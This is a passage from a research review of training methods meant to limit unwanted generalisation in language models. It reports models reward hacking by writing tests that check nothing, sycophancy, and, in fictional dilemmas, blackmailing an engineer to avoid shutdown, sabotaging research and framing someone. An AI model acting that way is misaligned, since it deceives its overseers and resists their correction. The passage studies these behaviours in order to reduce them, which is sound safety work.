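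ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how the method separates the candidates. DivDis, a published method with a similar aim, trains one network with several outputs. All of them have to fit the labelled data, but training penalizes agreement between them on unlabelled data. The outputs therefore depend on different cues, and a person can choose among them later.

This approach needs inputs on which the candidates disagree, and ACE took these from the new setting. If the shift comes without warning, the agent has no such inputs until it is acting in the new setting. The right goal also has to be among the candidates. If an agent keeps "get the coin" and "go right" but the designers wanted it to avoid the monsters, neither averaging the two nor choosing between them will help. Armstrong and colleagues tested on only one game.

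Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, let an instruction select the cue for each input. They add a separate set of small trainable weight changes for each kind of evidence, such as the plot of a film and the look of its poster. An instruction such as "ignore visual appearance" sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each set:

W' = W + g₁ΔW₁ + g₂ΔW₂ + …

Here W is a frozen weight matrix of the original model, each ΔW is a learned set of changes to W, and each g is a gate. If the gate for plot is 0.9 and the gate for appearance is 0.1, the model applies most of the changes learned for plot and few of those learned for appearance. In training, instructions to rely on the core evidence are paired with the true label, and instructions to rely on the shortcut are paired with a label the shortcut would predict.

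Developers deliberately add the gates as selection signals. The gates depend only on the instruction, so they can't adjust when the input changes. A user has to know that the poster has become misleading and say so, and there is no gate for a cue that developers didn't foresee. The frozen weights W may also rely on the shortcut, which the gates can't prevent.

### Confining what training changes

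The remaining methods are intended to limit where a model shows unwanted behaviour learned in training, rather than to stop it from learning that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues proposed that a default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, and they developed persona-preserving regularisation to protect that persona. The model trains under one system prompt while a penalty keeps its answers under the default prompt close to those of the original model.

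The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning, the team used the form that is large when the trained model often does something the original model almost never did. Suppose the original model would cheat on 0.1% of coding problems and the trained one cheats on 50%. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) = 2.76

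Reversing the roles of the two models gives 0.69, a much weaker penalty on the new behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, using programming problems and a flawed grader. The grader accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error, so a model could earn full reward by writing a test that checked nothing. The team counted an answer as reward hacking if it used this trick and its solution was wrong. They trained under a prompt about being a programmer and tested under four prompts, one of which forbade hacking. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four prompts and the range of hacking rates:

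| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| Standard penalty on any change in the model's answers | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, so that the model learns to do it only on request. It reduced hacking, but inconsistently. The standard penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the gain in accuracy. Persona-preserving regularisation kept the gain, but this was only about 4.5 points, which is smaller than the spread between runs under some prompts.

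Hacking also disappeared under the programmer prompt, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has to try an exploit before reinforcement learning can reward it, and that the penalty made such attempts rarer in every context.

When the training examples demonstrate the behaviour directly, the penalty greatly reduces it under other prompts but barely changes it under the training prompt. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model hacked 87.9% of the time under that prompt and 87.1% under others. With the penalty, it hacked 86.7% of the time under the training prompt and 24.5% under others.

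Behaviour that remains in one context can reappear when an unexpected input resembles that context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this problem with three other remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with harmless examples, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Models that passed the standard tests could still show the same broad misalignment when the prompt contained certain triggers, which were hard to predict. The study didn't cover persona-preserving regularisation, but in the Llama result a behaviour similarly remains under one prompt.

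Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend to contexts that build up over a long conversation or come from a document. Another weakness of the penalty is that it preserves whatever the original model did by default, including any reliance on shortcuts.

### Fine-tuning only the later layers

Most training settings don't change the line that relates a behaviour's probit-transformed rates on two topics, but Mukherjee and colleagues changed its slope by training only three consecutive layers. When they trained on medical questions, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 if they trained the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained the last three.

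To see what a lower slope does, suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5:

| Unsafe rate on the training topic | Rate on the other topic, slope 0.63 | Rate on the other topic, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |

If the intercepts are equal, the lower slope reduces the spread only after the model gives unsafe answers to more than half the training questions. The real intercepts can differ, but Mukherjee and colleagues also found less spread only after the model had learned the behaviour well.

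The slope was lower when only the last layers were trained than when only the first were, in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. For Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training the whole model. Varying the rank of low-rank updates or the strength of weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only early layers sometimes made the spread worse. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medical questions to extreme sports was 1.15 for the first layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last layers.

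For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that a model treats new topics as if they were familiar.

Nobody knows why later layers limit the spread of unsafe advice. Middle layers may hold a general feature for unsafe behaviour, with late layers coming after it. Steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers, but the slope under steering showed no consistent trend with depth. A developer who trains only the last layers to limit the spread of a new behaviour therefore can't tell in advance whether it will spread like unsafe advice or like sycophancy. The lower slope also only reduces the spread, so the behaviour can still appear on untested topics.

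### Teaching reasons

Developers can also choose training examples that point to the intended rule more clearly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could do something harmful to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged across three tests covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

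The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always declined to do harm, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within the rules, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers explained the ethical reasons for declining, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With about three times as much of this data (85 million tokens), the rate fell to about 1%.

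Just 3 million tokens of conversations that looked much less like the tests lowered the rate as much as the 85 million had. In these conversations, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a considered answer in line with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model also did better on a broader automated audit.

Most of the effect came from the quality of the answers. The team normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped this step but kept the same questions, the rate was 19%.

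These results show a change in behaviour but not which representation produced it. Kutasov and colleagues think that earlier safety training contained too few examples of an AI using tools, so in unfamiliar agent tasks the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. In support, they found that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

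At least three changes inside the model could explain the improvement. Training might have given more weight to an existing well-behaved persona, taught the model new features for ethical considerations, or taught it to write about ethics before it acts. If the persona explanation is right, an interchange intervention on a persona direction, between the models before and after training, should transfer the behaviour. If the third explanation is right, the improvement should shrink when the model has to act without writing anything first. The team ran neither test and says it lacks a complete explanation of why its methods work.

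Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason in post-training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models scored about the same whether they had been trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The two teams used different models, documents and later training. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have helped preserve the effect, while training aimed at reasoning would do less to preserve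 it.

Training on reasons could fail under an unforeseen shift if the model doesn't recognise that a situation raises an ethical question and so doesn't apply what it learned. It could also fail if later training rewards the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage it. Their tests also can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.
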